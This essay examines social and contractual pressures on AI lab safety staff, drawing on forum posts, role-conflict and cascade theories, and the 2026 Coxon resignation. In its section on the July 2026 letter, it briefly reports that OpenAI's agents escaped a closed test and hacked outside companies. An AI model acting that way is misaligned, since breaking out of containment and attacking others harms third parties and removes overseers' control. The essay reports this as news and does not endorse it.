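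A safety researcher could plausibly do the same. She might tell an executive that a fault will embarrass the company, encourage engineers to test earlier, and tell friends that she would like a treaty to stop all the labs. All three statements could be sincere. The study is better evidence for this pattern than a general theory of stigma, because it concerns people hired to reduce a harm their employer helped to cause. But the interviews took place in one country and concerned a different danger. Few environmental specialists believed, as an AI safety researcher might, that their own team's next product could escape human control.

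Switching between identities is also easier when the groups rarely meet, but product engineers, safety researchers and activists in San Francisco may read the same forums. If the researcher calls a release "reasonable" at work and "reckless" in a forum post, someone will eventually come across both. She could use the same words with everyone, but at least one group will usually dislike them.

### Comparing the theory with what safety staff have said

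Carlsmith, who works for Anthropic and supports a global agreement to hold back superintelligence, fits the description of a tempered radical well. When a reader questioned his decision to take shares, he replied that Anthropic's stated mission is roughly to do what is best for the world with regard to AI. In some sense, then, every employee's job includes making sure money does not lead them to increase the danger. On this view, opposing a profitable launch for the right reasons can be loyal to both the company and the cause. He added that people might not live up to it.

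His reply also shows why the theory is hard to test. Someone following Ashforth and Kreiner could call it reframing, while a colleague could call it an accurate reading of the company's mission. If praise for an employer counts as a defence against stigma and criticism counts as tempered radicalism, the theories can explain almost anything an employee writes. A more informative test would be to ask safety staff to describe their job separately to a product manager and to an activist, then compare the descriptions. If people with close ties to both groups described the job the same way to each, the comparison with environmental specialists would look much weaker.

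Another Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought that their shares had very little effect on their judgement. They considered other influences much more important, including their social environment, a stable, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and the pull of belonging to an inner circle. This supports the idea that people adapt to the group around them, but it is one person's view of their own biases, and the employee did not mention feeling torn between two groups.

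Departures fit the theory less well. David Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture in October but praised his coworkers, which suggests that he still felt some loyalty to them. Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had left Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In November he joined the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. The research on role conflict suggests that some people will leave, but it can't show that conflict between activists and colleagues caused either departure. Coxon's explanation, that he had come to think the work was too dangerous, could account for his departure without any social pressure.

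### When the company and the community agree

The theory predicts the least conflict where the company and the community want the same thing. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that after Coxon resigned, chief executives of frontier labs called for a slowdown in AI development. A safety researcher who asked for more time that month could cite her own chief executive, and a request that would once have marked her as an activist was now close to the company's public position.

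Safety staff and executives can agree that the industry should slow down but disagree about delaying their own company's next launch. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to turn the warnings into action. By late November, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were accusing management of putting the race above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), which repeated a report by Axios. A chief executive can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still refuse to be the only one. A researcher who wants a delay would then have the company's support in public but not in its launch decisions. Activists may also judge her more harshly, since they can ask why she is helping to build technology that even her chief executive thinks is advancing too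 fast.

The same reports give some reason to doubt that safety staff are a low-status minority among product people. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading the dissent at frontier companies. A company can't easily dismiss its most valued researchers as obstacles, and a junior safety tester may feel less exposed when they share her concerns. If the main disagreement is between researchers and management, she may have allies among the engineers whose launch she is trying to delay.

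Activists are not a single group either. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes competing voices and ideologies. One critic may want the researcher to resign, while another may want her to stay and press for regulation. One group may fully support her choice, which would protect her from much of the others' disapproval.

Some safety staff may have no conflict of this kind because they never belonged to the AI safety community. A security engineer who left a bank to protect a model from theft might find the protesters annoying or persuasive, but would not lose an old identity by disagreeing with them. Someone who belongs to the community but no longer cares what product colleagues think would also avoid the conflict. Role conflict requires a person to care about both groups, and nobody has counted how many safety staff do.

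## Friendships and shared social circles

Lab employees, their critics and the funders of safety research move in overlapping social circles, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, so criticism of a person's job can often come from a friend, which makes it harder to ignore. Most of the evidence about how this affects friendships comes from forum posts, usually by people outside the labs. Psychologists and political scientists have studied exclusion and divided loyalties more systematically, but not among lab staff.

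### How small the network is

Transformer reported that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without a handful of "close friends, coworkers, and lovers" in their own office or at a frontier lab. Some researchers live with, date and chat online only with people from the same circles, and many of their funders work in the same few buildings. These are a reporter's impressions, and nobody has measured how common such friendships are. Transformer also has ties to the field, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, funds much of it.

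The careers of Paul Christiano and his wife show how a small number of people can link many institutions. Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where the model-testing nonprofit METR began as a project. When Transformer described these ties, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. He has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transformer's sources said people generally handle such ties in good faith, but the ties can still look like conflicts of interest.

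Some of these social ties are current or former marriages. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* objects to how two senior people at Anthropic described its relationship with effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, had told WIRED that she didn't identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, had said that the movement was not a theme of the organisation. The post points to Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's co-founder, and to Askell's former marriage to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Both women may have described their own views accurately, since people don't have to share the politics of a current or former spouse, but these marriages make the argument about Anthropic's place in the movement partly about their families.

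Social ties can make hiring easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew. This saves time in a fast-moving field, but it also means that people who fall out with a friend may miss hearing about their next job.

Anthropic's growing wealth has added another strain. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (abrahamrowe, 2026), a May forum post by someone leaving a job to start a charity, described daily pressure to move to San Francisco, where people promised the writer ten to a thousand times as much influence over the future. The writer used to trust strangers in the effective altruism movement more than almost anyone else. Now some seemed to want to "step on my shoulders" to reach richer and more powerful friends, and many acquaintances were spending more time trying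 to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. Employees who get that kind of attention may struggle to tell who would still be their friend if they left the company.

People whose friends are outside the movement can leave it more easily. One forum user, who was quitting the movement's online spaces one by one, explained that their friends and close relationships were unconnected to it. A safety researcher whose housemates work in the field would have much more to lose by leaving.

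### Elmore's farewell post

Holly Elmore organised effective altruism groups at Harvard and worked for the research organisation Rethink Priorities before she led PauseAI US. In late 2025, she wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that the movement had been something like an extended family, and that it had forced her to choose between it and doing the right thing. In a follow-up, *You can just leave EA*, she told readers who valued their friends in the movement that they could keep the friends and drop the label. She thought a friendship that could not survive that wasn't a good one.

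Elmore made her own break on 24 December 2025, with *“Influence from within” on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*. The post is undated, but her forum profile lists it between two comments she made that evening. She announced that she would stop using her account and would mute or block many members elsewhere. She would also stop going to parties where she had to be nice to lab employees, because that let them feel included in safety work while, in her view, they were betraying humanity. "If you work for an AI lab, we will not be friends", she wrote, but employees could still contact her if they wanted to pass on damaging information or needed help leaving.

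Her main reason was consistency, as she had decided that trying to change effective altruism from within was the same mistake she accused lab employees of making. She also wrote that her history with its members had kept her from treating them as opponents. She now planned to focus on the wider public, which she believed was on her side.

Elmore offered employees a way to resume the friendship, which many people who end friendships don't do. But her offer mostly suits someone who has already decided to quit. An employee with early doubts would probably rather talk to a friend who disagrees with them than to someone who has just said they can't be friends.

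Some objections came from her own supporters. One reader, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of her earlier posts, replied, "I don't think writing off people like me is a good idea." Another donor agreed that some people in the movement were making catastrophe more likely but thought it unfair to blame everyone. A third commenter cited a survey of forum users in which only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached.

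Those figures are good evidence against the claim that the movement wants a race. However, as another commenter replied, Elmore was mainly criticising people who think the labs could well kill everyone and are still friendly with the staff. Someone can support a pause in a survey and still have dinner with an Anthropic employee.

This approach can also push away allies, as an argument under her earlier post shows. Tristan, a commenter, had worked on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress, a strategy close to PauseAI US's own. When he criticised Elmore's tone, she accused him of threatening not to care about the danger because she had made him uncomfortable, and told him that PauseAI didn't need him. A former teammate of Tristan's suggested that Elmore was sometimes "shooting at the wrong targets". Tristan replied that Elmore's answer "takes the door you were already closing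 and slams it shut". Another reader defended her, saying that an antagonistic tone attracts people who are tired of the movement's polite professionalism. Neither side could say how many people the tone had won or lost.

Friendships between critics outside the labs can suffer too. In February 2024, after taking part in a protest at OpenAI, Mikhail Samin accused its organisers of misleading people about the company's work with the Pentagon. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, Elmore admitted that the original press release contained an error, which she had tried to correct, but denied any deception. She had helped Samin with his projects and shown him around when he visited Berkeley, and she wrote that his accusation left her in tears at what should have been a celebration. Samin replied that her distress saddened him, but he maintained that the final wording was misleading.

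Elmore thinks people who agree about nearly everything have the fiercest conflicts, because they can see exactly where they differ. She told Shapira that the remaining difference was enormous to her, though some would call this the narcissism of small differences. Her protests had already strained some of her closest relationships in the safety community, according to the episode description for Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025). She has since moved from San Francisco to Washington, mainly to be nearer to elected officials.

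Elmore's posts are good evidence of her own reasons and feelings, but not of how many friends at the labs she still had by then or what those friends thought of losing her.

### When friendship protects a lab

Friends can also make people slower to criticise a lab. In *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, Elmore (2025) imagined a forum user in 1858 who won't oppose a slave-owning relative because "He's my uncle!" The post scored minus 23. One reader, who compares factory farming to slavery, still found her comparison unsavoury because slavery was a real atrocity, while an AI disaster is only a possibility. Another cited the New York Manumission Society, which promoted gradual emancipation even though more than half its members owned slaves.

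That example supports both sides. People with personal ties to a harmful system organised against part of it. But the society also considered a plan for members to free their own slaves over a period of years, and the plan failed. People may find it easier to campaign for a general reform than to ask a friend to give up something valuable.

One commenter on Elmore's farewell post thought the main reason more people don't object to lab jobs was "social conformity and fear of social risk". The commenter also suggested, more charitably, that most people aren't well placed to judge whether working from the inside makes sense, so they defer to others who support it. Elmore has made a similar complaint about members who dismiss PauseAI because they think their friends won't support it. These are guesses about other people's motives, and some of those people may have considered a pause and rejected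 it.

A friend's good character can also count in an employer's favour. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic, calebp wrote that Carlsmith seemed exceptionally thoughtful, altruistic and earnest, which made calebp feel good about the move. Those qualities are reasonable evidence of how carefully Carlsmith made his decision, but much weaker evidence of what Anthropic will do.

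In the discussion of Carlsmith's shares, a commenter recalled an earlier argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something probably distorts a person's judgement more than owning equity does. The commenter concluded that employees should refuse the equity and also make an explicit plan for handling the influence of the people they spend the most time with, although others sometimes use the argument to suggest that the equity hardly matters. The commenter thought pessimists about AI needed such a plan too, since they also have friends who agree with them.

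Employees can't sensibly give up their friends the way they can sell or give away shares. Carlsmith planned to keep thinking about his equity and to discuss it with colleagues and other friends. Their advice will be most useful if some of them have no stake in his decision.

NickLaing, a forum user who works in global health in Uganda, complained that members dislike giving any weight to conflicts of interest and tell people to stick to the argument. Another user replied that people on the forum constantly discuss how safety staff drift into making AI more powerful, and asked for examples of anyone being told not to raise a conflict. Even if the forum generally tolerates such comments, raising a friend's conflict of interest is probably harder when the friend will read it.

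Ben West, another commenter in that discussion, doubted that the labs had corrupted many people. He knew of only a few who had taken jobs making models more capable, and they seemed to him predisposed to find such work acceptable. One had realised during a safety fellowship that they didn't fit in, because they weren't worried about human extinction the way the other fellows were. People like this may choose friends who already share their views.

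Lab employees and their critics also exchange information and criticism through friendships, and critics who refuse to talk to lab employees lose that chance. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed lab researchers off the record, some of them friends, told Qureshi in June 2026 that most of the public don't know anyone at a lab whom they could simply tell to worry. Critics in the Bay Area often know someone who works at one. According to a comment on Eevee's post about "selling out", a guest at a party politely asked an Anthropic developer how likely a catastrophe was. The developer said 50 per cent, and explained that his job was to make AI more capable.

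Withdrawal can also be partial. Habryka thought a person's job should affect their standing in the community, but in the same discussion he said he might still ask people who build more capable AI for advice or welcome an occasional contribution from them. He said he reacted differently to people in safety jobs.

### Experiments on exclusion and studies of mixed networks

Diana Mutz's *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (2002) used national surveys of Americans and found that people who encountered more disagreement in their political discussions took less part in politics and tended to decide later how to vote. Mutz proposed two explanations. Hearing good arguments from both sides can make people less sure of their own view, and people may prefer not to take a public stand if they expect any stand to annoy someone they know.

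A safety researcher with friends at PauseAI and friends on a product team might stay away from a march because her friends have made her uncertain, or because she doesn't want to explain herself at work on Monday. The surveys can't show that disagreement caused people to withdraw, since people who care little about politics may also care little whether their friends agree with them. A later meta-analysis of 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) found practically no overall relationship between exposure to disagreement and political participation, with a correlation of 0.002.

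The evidence that exclusion hurts is much stronger. For *Cyberostracism* (2000), Williams, Cheung and Choi recruited 1,486 people from 62 countries to play an online game of catch with two other players, who were secretly controlled by a computer. The less often the others threw them the ball, the worse participants felt and the less they felt they belonged. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (2015), by Hartgerink and colleagues, combined 120 studies using this kind of game, with 11,869 participants. The average effect was more than 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical excluded player was worse off than about 92 per cent of included ones.

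People mind being excluded even by groups they despise. In *The KKK Won't Let Me Play* (2007), Gonsalkorale and Williams found that participants felt hurt when players they believed were Ku Klux Klan supporters left them out of a game. A safety researcher with a low opinion of certain activists may still feel bad when they turn away from her at a party.

In a second experiment, Williams, Cheung and Choi found that excluded players were more likely to conform in a later task. If the same happens at AI companies, a researcher whose old friends drop her might rely more on her coworkers and adopt more of their views, which is the opposite of what Elmore wants. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the games lasted minutes and involved strangers who gave no reason for ignoring anyone. Being dropped by a friend of ten years who explains her objections and offers help with leaving is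 quite different, and could hurt more or be easier to accept.

### What safety staff have said about their friends

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, has come closest to describing this pressure from the inside. Replying to Elmore in June 2025, he wrote that he had struggled a lot with courage, especially while at OpenAI. He said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that doing so might well kill everyone. He thought that peer pressure, money and status had strong effects, "including on people who think they are unaffected". He didn't say he had lost any friends by working at OpenAI or by leaving.

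The people West had heard from who regretted their work on making AI more capable most often said they had known they disagreed with the leadership but thought leaving would be even worse. He didn't say whether they were afraid of losing friends, income or influence over the company. If Anthropic asked him how to prevent such regrets, he would focus on giving people something to do once they realised a colleague was corrupt.

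As of December 2026, no current or former safety employee at an AI lab appears to have published a detailed account of losing a friend over the job, or of repairing a friendship damaged by it. People whose friendships survived have little reason to write about them, and those who lost a friend may not want to embarrass someone they still see socially.

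## What makes safety staff speak or stay silent

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had struggled with courage at OpenAI. When he left in 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The news site Vox exposed the terms that May, and OpenAI backed down.

A contract like that can silence even a courageous person. Someone who never signed one may keep quiet to protect a career or a friendship, or because they have nothing to complain about. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explains a person's silence.

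Leaked documents and the companies' own admissions show what some of the contracts required. The evidence about informal pressure is weaker. It consists mostly of what a few employees have written about themselves, and the main theories of why people hide their opinions come from research on politics and crowds.

### Contracts and company approval

Confidentiality agreements forbid employees from revealing information such as training methods and unreleased results. Even critics of the labs might want some of these rules, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help others do the same. The rules mostly cover information rather than opinions, so a researcher can usually say that her company is moving too fast. But the agreement may stop her from describing the test that convinced her, which would leave readers unable to check her evidence.

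Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism even when it is true and reveals no secrets. OpenAI's version also forbade signers to mention that the agreement existed, so the public couldn't tell who had signed one. Anthropic also put secret non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, but dropped them in 2024.

A company may also want to approve what its employees publish. A reviewer can catch an accidental leak, or a sentence that investors might mistake for an official statement, but can also delay a critical essay until nobody is interested in it, or ask for so many changes that the writer gives up. This kind of silence is especially hard to measure because readers never learn that the essay existed.

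### Carlsmith's arrangement with Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, who started work at Anthropic in November 2025, says he can write about most topics without the company's permission. He still showed the essay announcing his move to the communications staff of both Anthropic and his old employer, Open Philanthropy, before he posted it, and he told readers that he was speaking only for himself. Anthropic therefore knew before he started how dangerous he thought its work was.

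The arrangement removes one formal limit, but Carlsmith still expected informal pressure. A writer may hold back an essay because colleagues he likes will read it, even if no manager has forbidden it.

It is also unclear how many other people could get the same terms. Carlsmith was an established philosopher with a good job elsewhere, so he could risk asking. A new graduate with one offer has less bargaining power and may not think to ask.

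An exchange under the essay shows how easily outsiders can misread silence. A reader could not find Carlsmith's name on the Statement on Superintelligence, though several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition and might still sign, but he was unsure what sort of public support it should require and had not had time to work that out. Anyone who saw only that his name was missing might have concluded that he opposed a prohibition or was afraid to ask for one.

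### Penalties from colleagues and from critics

A researcher who criticises her employer in public may worry about her next promotion, or her next job in a field where many employers know each other. Her coworkers may feel accused. At Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November, a widely read warning could also cost them money. They have a fair complaint if she went public before giving them a chance to fix the problem.

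Critics of the labs can also make it harder for staff to speak. Greg Colbourn answered Carlsmith's essay by quoting Carlsmith's own doubts as reasons not to take the job. An employee who says publicly that AI might kill everyone can expect somebody to ask why they still work there. The question is reasonable, but colleagues who hold the same view privately rarely have to answer it.

Pressure from critics can also lead safety staff to speak out. A researcher whose friends ask her every month what she really thinks of her employer may find it easier to answer once, in public, than to keep avoiding the question.

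### Kuran's account of hidden opinions

The economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes preference falsification, which means misstating one's private beliefs in public because of social pressure. A researcher who tells her team she is excited about a launch she considers reckless is doing this. Saying nothing would not count, but her coworkers might take her silence for agreement.

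In Kuran's account, people weigh the outcome they want, how others will treat them for what they say, and the satisfaction of being honest. One person's statement seldom changes the outcome much, so the choice usually depends on whether reputation or honesty matters more to them. Suppose a safety researcher who opposes a launch values honesty at 5 and expects her colleagues' displeasure to hurt her by 8. She keeps quiet. If several coworkers then criticise the launch, the displeasure is spread over more people and might hurt her by only 4. She now speaks, although her opinion of the launch has not changed.

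In a preference cascade, each person who speaks honestly makes it easier for the next to do so, and opinions that people have hidden for years can come out within days. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. People had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that each underestimated how many others shared it.

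Someone who belongs to two groups can hide different opinions from each. A safety researcher may exaggerate her enthusiasm for the company's plans at work and her disillusionment at a party with activists. The hidden opinion need not be critical. At a lab where the senior staff are very worried about extinction, an engineer who finds the idea far-fetched may decide not to say so.

### Granovetter's hundred people

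The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much a group's behavior can depend on a single person. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, another has 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 has now seen one rioter and joins in. That makes two, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

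If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same, the riot would end with one person. The first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in, because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting first. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but a newspaper would report a lone vandal instead of a mob.

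For any set of thresholds, once *n* people have acted, everyone whose threshold is *n* or lower acts next. The process stops when nobody new acts.

The same arithmetic could apply to 100 employees who privately object to a launch and whose thresholds for speaking run from 0 to 99. Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 hears her manager say that promotion depends on loyalty, or watches activists tell the first speaker to resign. If she now needs two people to speak before her, 99 of the 100 stay silent. But suppose a friend of one of the two people who now have a threshold of 2 promises him a job if he loses this one. If he decides that one earlier speaker is enough, the thresholds again run from 0 to 99, and everyone speaks.

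Granovetter recognised that people may give a friend's example more weight than a stranger's, but the simple model leaves this out. A junior researcher might care more about one admired team leader than about fifty people in another department. Employees may also have no idea how many coworkers agree with them, whereas the model assumes that everyone can see how many others have acted.

In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to make their views known to one another through an open letter. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Nearly a thousand people signed, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

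### Achiam's criticism of the subpoenas

Joshua Achiam spoke without that kind of group around him. In October 2025 he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, a job concerned with keeping the company to its stated purpose. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk over its restructuring and had subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home.

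Achiam replied in public that OpenAI's subpoenas didn't seem great, and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He thought OpenAI must not become a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. The company defended the subpoenas as a legitimate way to find out who was funding its critics.

The risk he described may have been smaller than he feared, since he stayed for another nine months and became the company's chief futurist before he left. But he couldn't have known that when he posted. His complaint was also limited to one action, which outsiders had already made public, and he revealed nothing confidential. Many colleagues who disagreed with him about the dangers of AI could have agreed with him about the subpoenas.

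### The July 2026 letter

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026 risked much less. They asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of them.

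A junior researcher at Anthropic could hardly be disloyal by signing a letter that the chief executive had also signed. OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, and the company published a supportive statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said it expected the world to need to pace AI's progress at some point and hoped to help develop the means. The letter's request was also mild. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted tools that could slow development if this ever became necessary. They did not ask their own employers to stop anything.

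The growth of the list gives a rough test of the threshold model. If many employees had been waiting for others to sign first, seeing 1,134 names should have led many of them to sign. The list passed 1,200 signatures within a day and 1,300 by early September, and an increase of roughly 15 per cent in six weeks looks small. But employees may have done their waiting earlier, while colleagues privately asked each other who else was going to sign, and nobody has published the order in which people agreed.

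The letter's effect is hard to judge. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* took it as a sign that other labs increasingly shared Anthropic's main worry, and in September several chief executives called for a slowdown. But they also had another reason to worry, because one week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its own agents had escaped a closed test and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that no earlier security breach had affected him so viscerally, and that the industry might have to pace development.

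### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be responsible.

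In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarised Coxon's argument that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Coxon did not claim that the work was fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

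SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) placed him on the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of a model's training. Because he was not on the safety staff, coworkers could not dismiss his concerns as part of his job. Campaigners who accuse lab employees of complicity usually blame people in jobs like his more than they blame safety researchers, yet many of these campaigners welcomed his statement.

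Reports differed on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Huamani (2026) wrote that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which some readers could take to mean three years at each. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before his shares would have vested, which takes six months. That leaves about two years and eight months at OpenAI. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), repeats a claim that he joined Anthropic in July, but he would then have been four months short of vesting, not two, so his own account is the better evidence.

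Coxon left Anthropic after four months. That is a short time to judge a company's culture, but long enough to hear what colleagues say about extinction. By leaving then, he gave up his Anthropic shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had also just criticised.

Coxon was also attacked in public. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thought Coxon's forecast was wrong but defended him against false claims about his length of service, a description of him as entry-level, and a thread that portrayed him without real evidence as a Democratic operative. An employee considering speaking out next would have seen those attacks as well as the praise.

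### The colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This may be preference falsification, in which people publicly misrepresent their private views.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

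Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that the most senior employees are the most concerned. In a copy of the post kept by The Code, Marks added that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and mentioned having signed the July letter. Marks also explained that the purpose of doing safety research at Anthropic was to make outcomes like extinction less likely. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

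All three still worked for the company they were describing. Early coverage reported no penalty for any of them, and on 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. A month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information. This suggests that a lab may tolerate a frightening opinion far more readily than a leak, though the two cases involved different companies.

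### Whether this was a preference cascade

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, called the episode a preference cascade. He thought people had already begun to admit that they believed AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation greatly accelerated this. Paddo agrees, and argues that the posts spread so far because of the replies, since one person's claim became much harder to dismiss once the head of alignment science had endorsed it with a number.

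The order of events fits this reading fairly well. One person resigned, a senior colleague publicly agreed, and others followed, including two members of OpenAI's safety staff who wrote that the labs should slow down. Hubinger's example probably counted for more than an ordinary employee's would have, because a researcher at Anthropic who had been afraid to give a number could now point to one from a team leader.

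But much of this was already public, and a preference cascade requires people to have been hiding their views. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a statement in May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI. Carlsmith had published a similar estimate ten months before Hubinger did. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned about self-improving AI and favoured a slowdown in an essay published two days before Coxon resigned, so he could not have been responding to Coxon. As Nolan noted, the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. Hubinger's frank statement that Anthropic had no plan was more striking than his estimate, but Carlsmith had already written that no company had an adequate one.

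Staff may have softened their public statements without hiding their basic view. That would fit Coxon's complaint about phrasing, and it would be a weaker form of falsification than Kuran described in Eastern Europe. A few named employees is also a small number for a cascade, and far more people had signed the July letter.

The leaders' tolerance could explain the replies without any cascade. By September, Amodei had signed a letter about pacing AI, and Altman had talked about pacing on a podcast. Employees who said that AI was dangerous and that the labs should slow down were close to what their bosses were saying. In Granovetter's terms, their thresholds may have been near 0 before Coxon wrote anything, and he just gave them an occasion to speak. At Stanford in November, Coxon said that the labs gave only "lip service" to slowing down, to prevent a mass exodus of staff (Grayson, 2026, *Former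 Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, employees already had some freedom to speak because their employers were afraid of losing them.

### Why the posts reached so many people

Most people who read Coxon's posts had no job at a lab to protect, so the size of the audience needs a separate explanation. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, according to paddo, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also describes Hubinger's support as having made the warning vastly more explosive. Altman replied to Leike in 2024 that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, so paddo is not quite right to contrast Hubinger's support with silence from the companies after earlier resignations.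 Hourly view counts could rule out Hubinger's reply as the main cause if they showed that the post was already spreading at a record rate before it.

Lichtenberg gave more weight to the public mood. When Leike resigned, few Americans had strong feelings about data centres. By September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos survey had found that 64 per cent thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity bills. People who already resented the industry may have been readier to believe an insider who said it was reckless. Nathan Lambert similarly argues in his AI newsletter, Interconnects, that the hacking incident and recent breakthroughs in mathematics had convinced more people outside the industry that AI might affect them.

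The press also had advance notice. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. Lambert guessed that Coxon had also told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to help. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's popular podcast came out the same day. People who want a resignation to be noticed normally plan this way, and Lambert saw no evidence of a political conspiracy. The planning probably helped the posts spread quickly at first, but it does little to explain why they reached far more people than other well-publicised warnings, or why Hubinger agreed with them.

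Readers may also have been copying each other. In an information cascade, people set aside their own judgement because so many others seem to know something. *Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights* (Brown, 2026) reviews three decades of research on how this affects managers, surgeons and investors. Lichtenberg also cited a related idea, the availability cascade, which Kuran developed with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not there is new evidence. Both processes can spread true claims as well as false ones, so a huge audience is not evidence that a claim is true.

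Information cascades and preference cascades can look identical from outside, since in both a few people speak and many follow. They differ in what the followers believed beforehand. In a preference cascade, employees already thought the danger was serious but had kept quiet, while in an information cascade they became more worried when they saw that Hubinger was. Researchers could ask lab staff what they had believed in August and what they had thought their coworkers believed, then check the answers against private messages from that month. If staff had been as worried as they later said but had badly underestimated their coworkers' worry, Mowshowitz's reading would look strong.

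The evidence so far suggests that Coxon gained a large audience through good planning and because the public was already uneasy about AI, and that several senior researchers with tolerant employers chose to support him. Their support may well have encouraged others, but nobody has shown that it led large numbers of lab staff to voice opinions they had been hiding.

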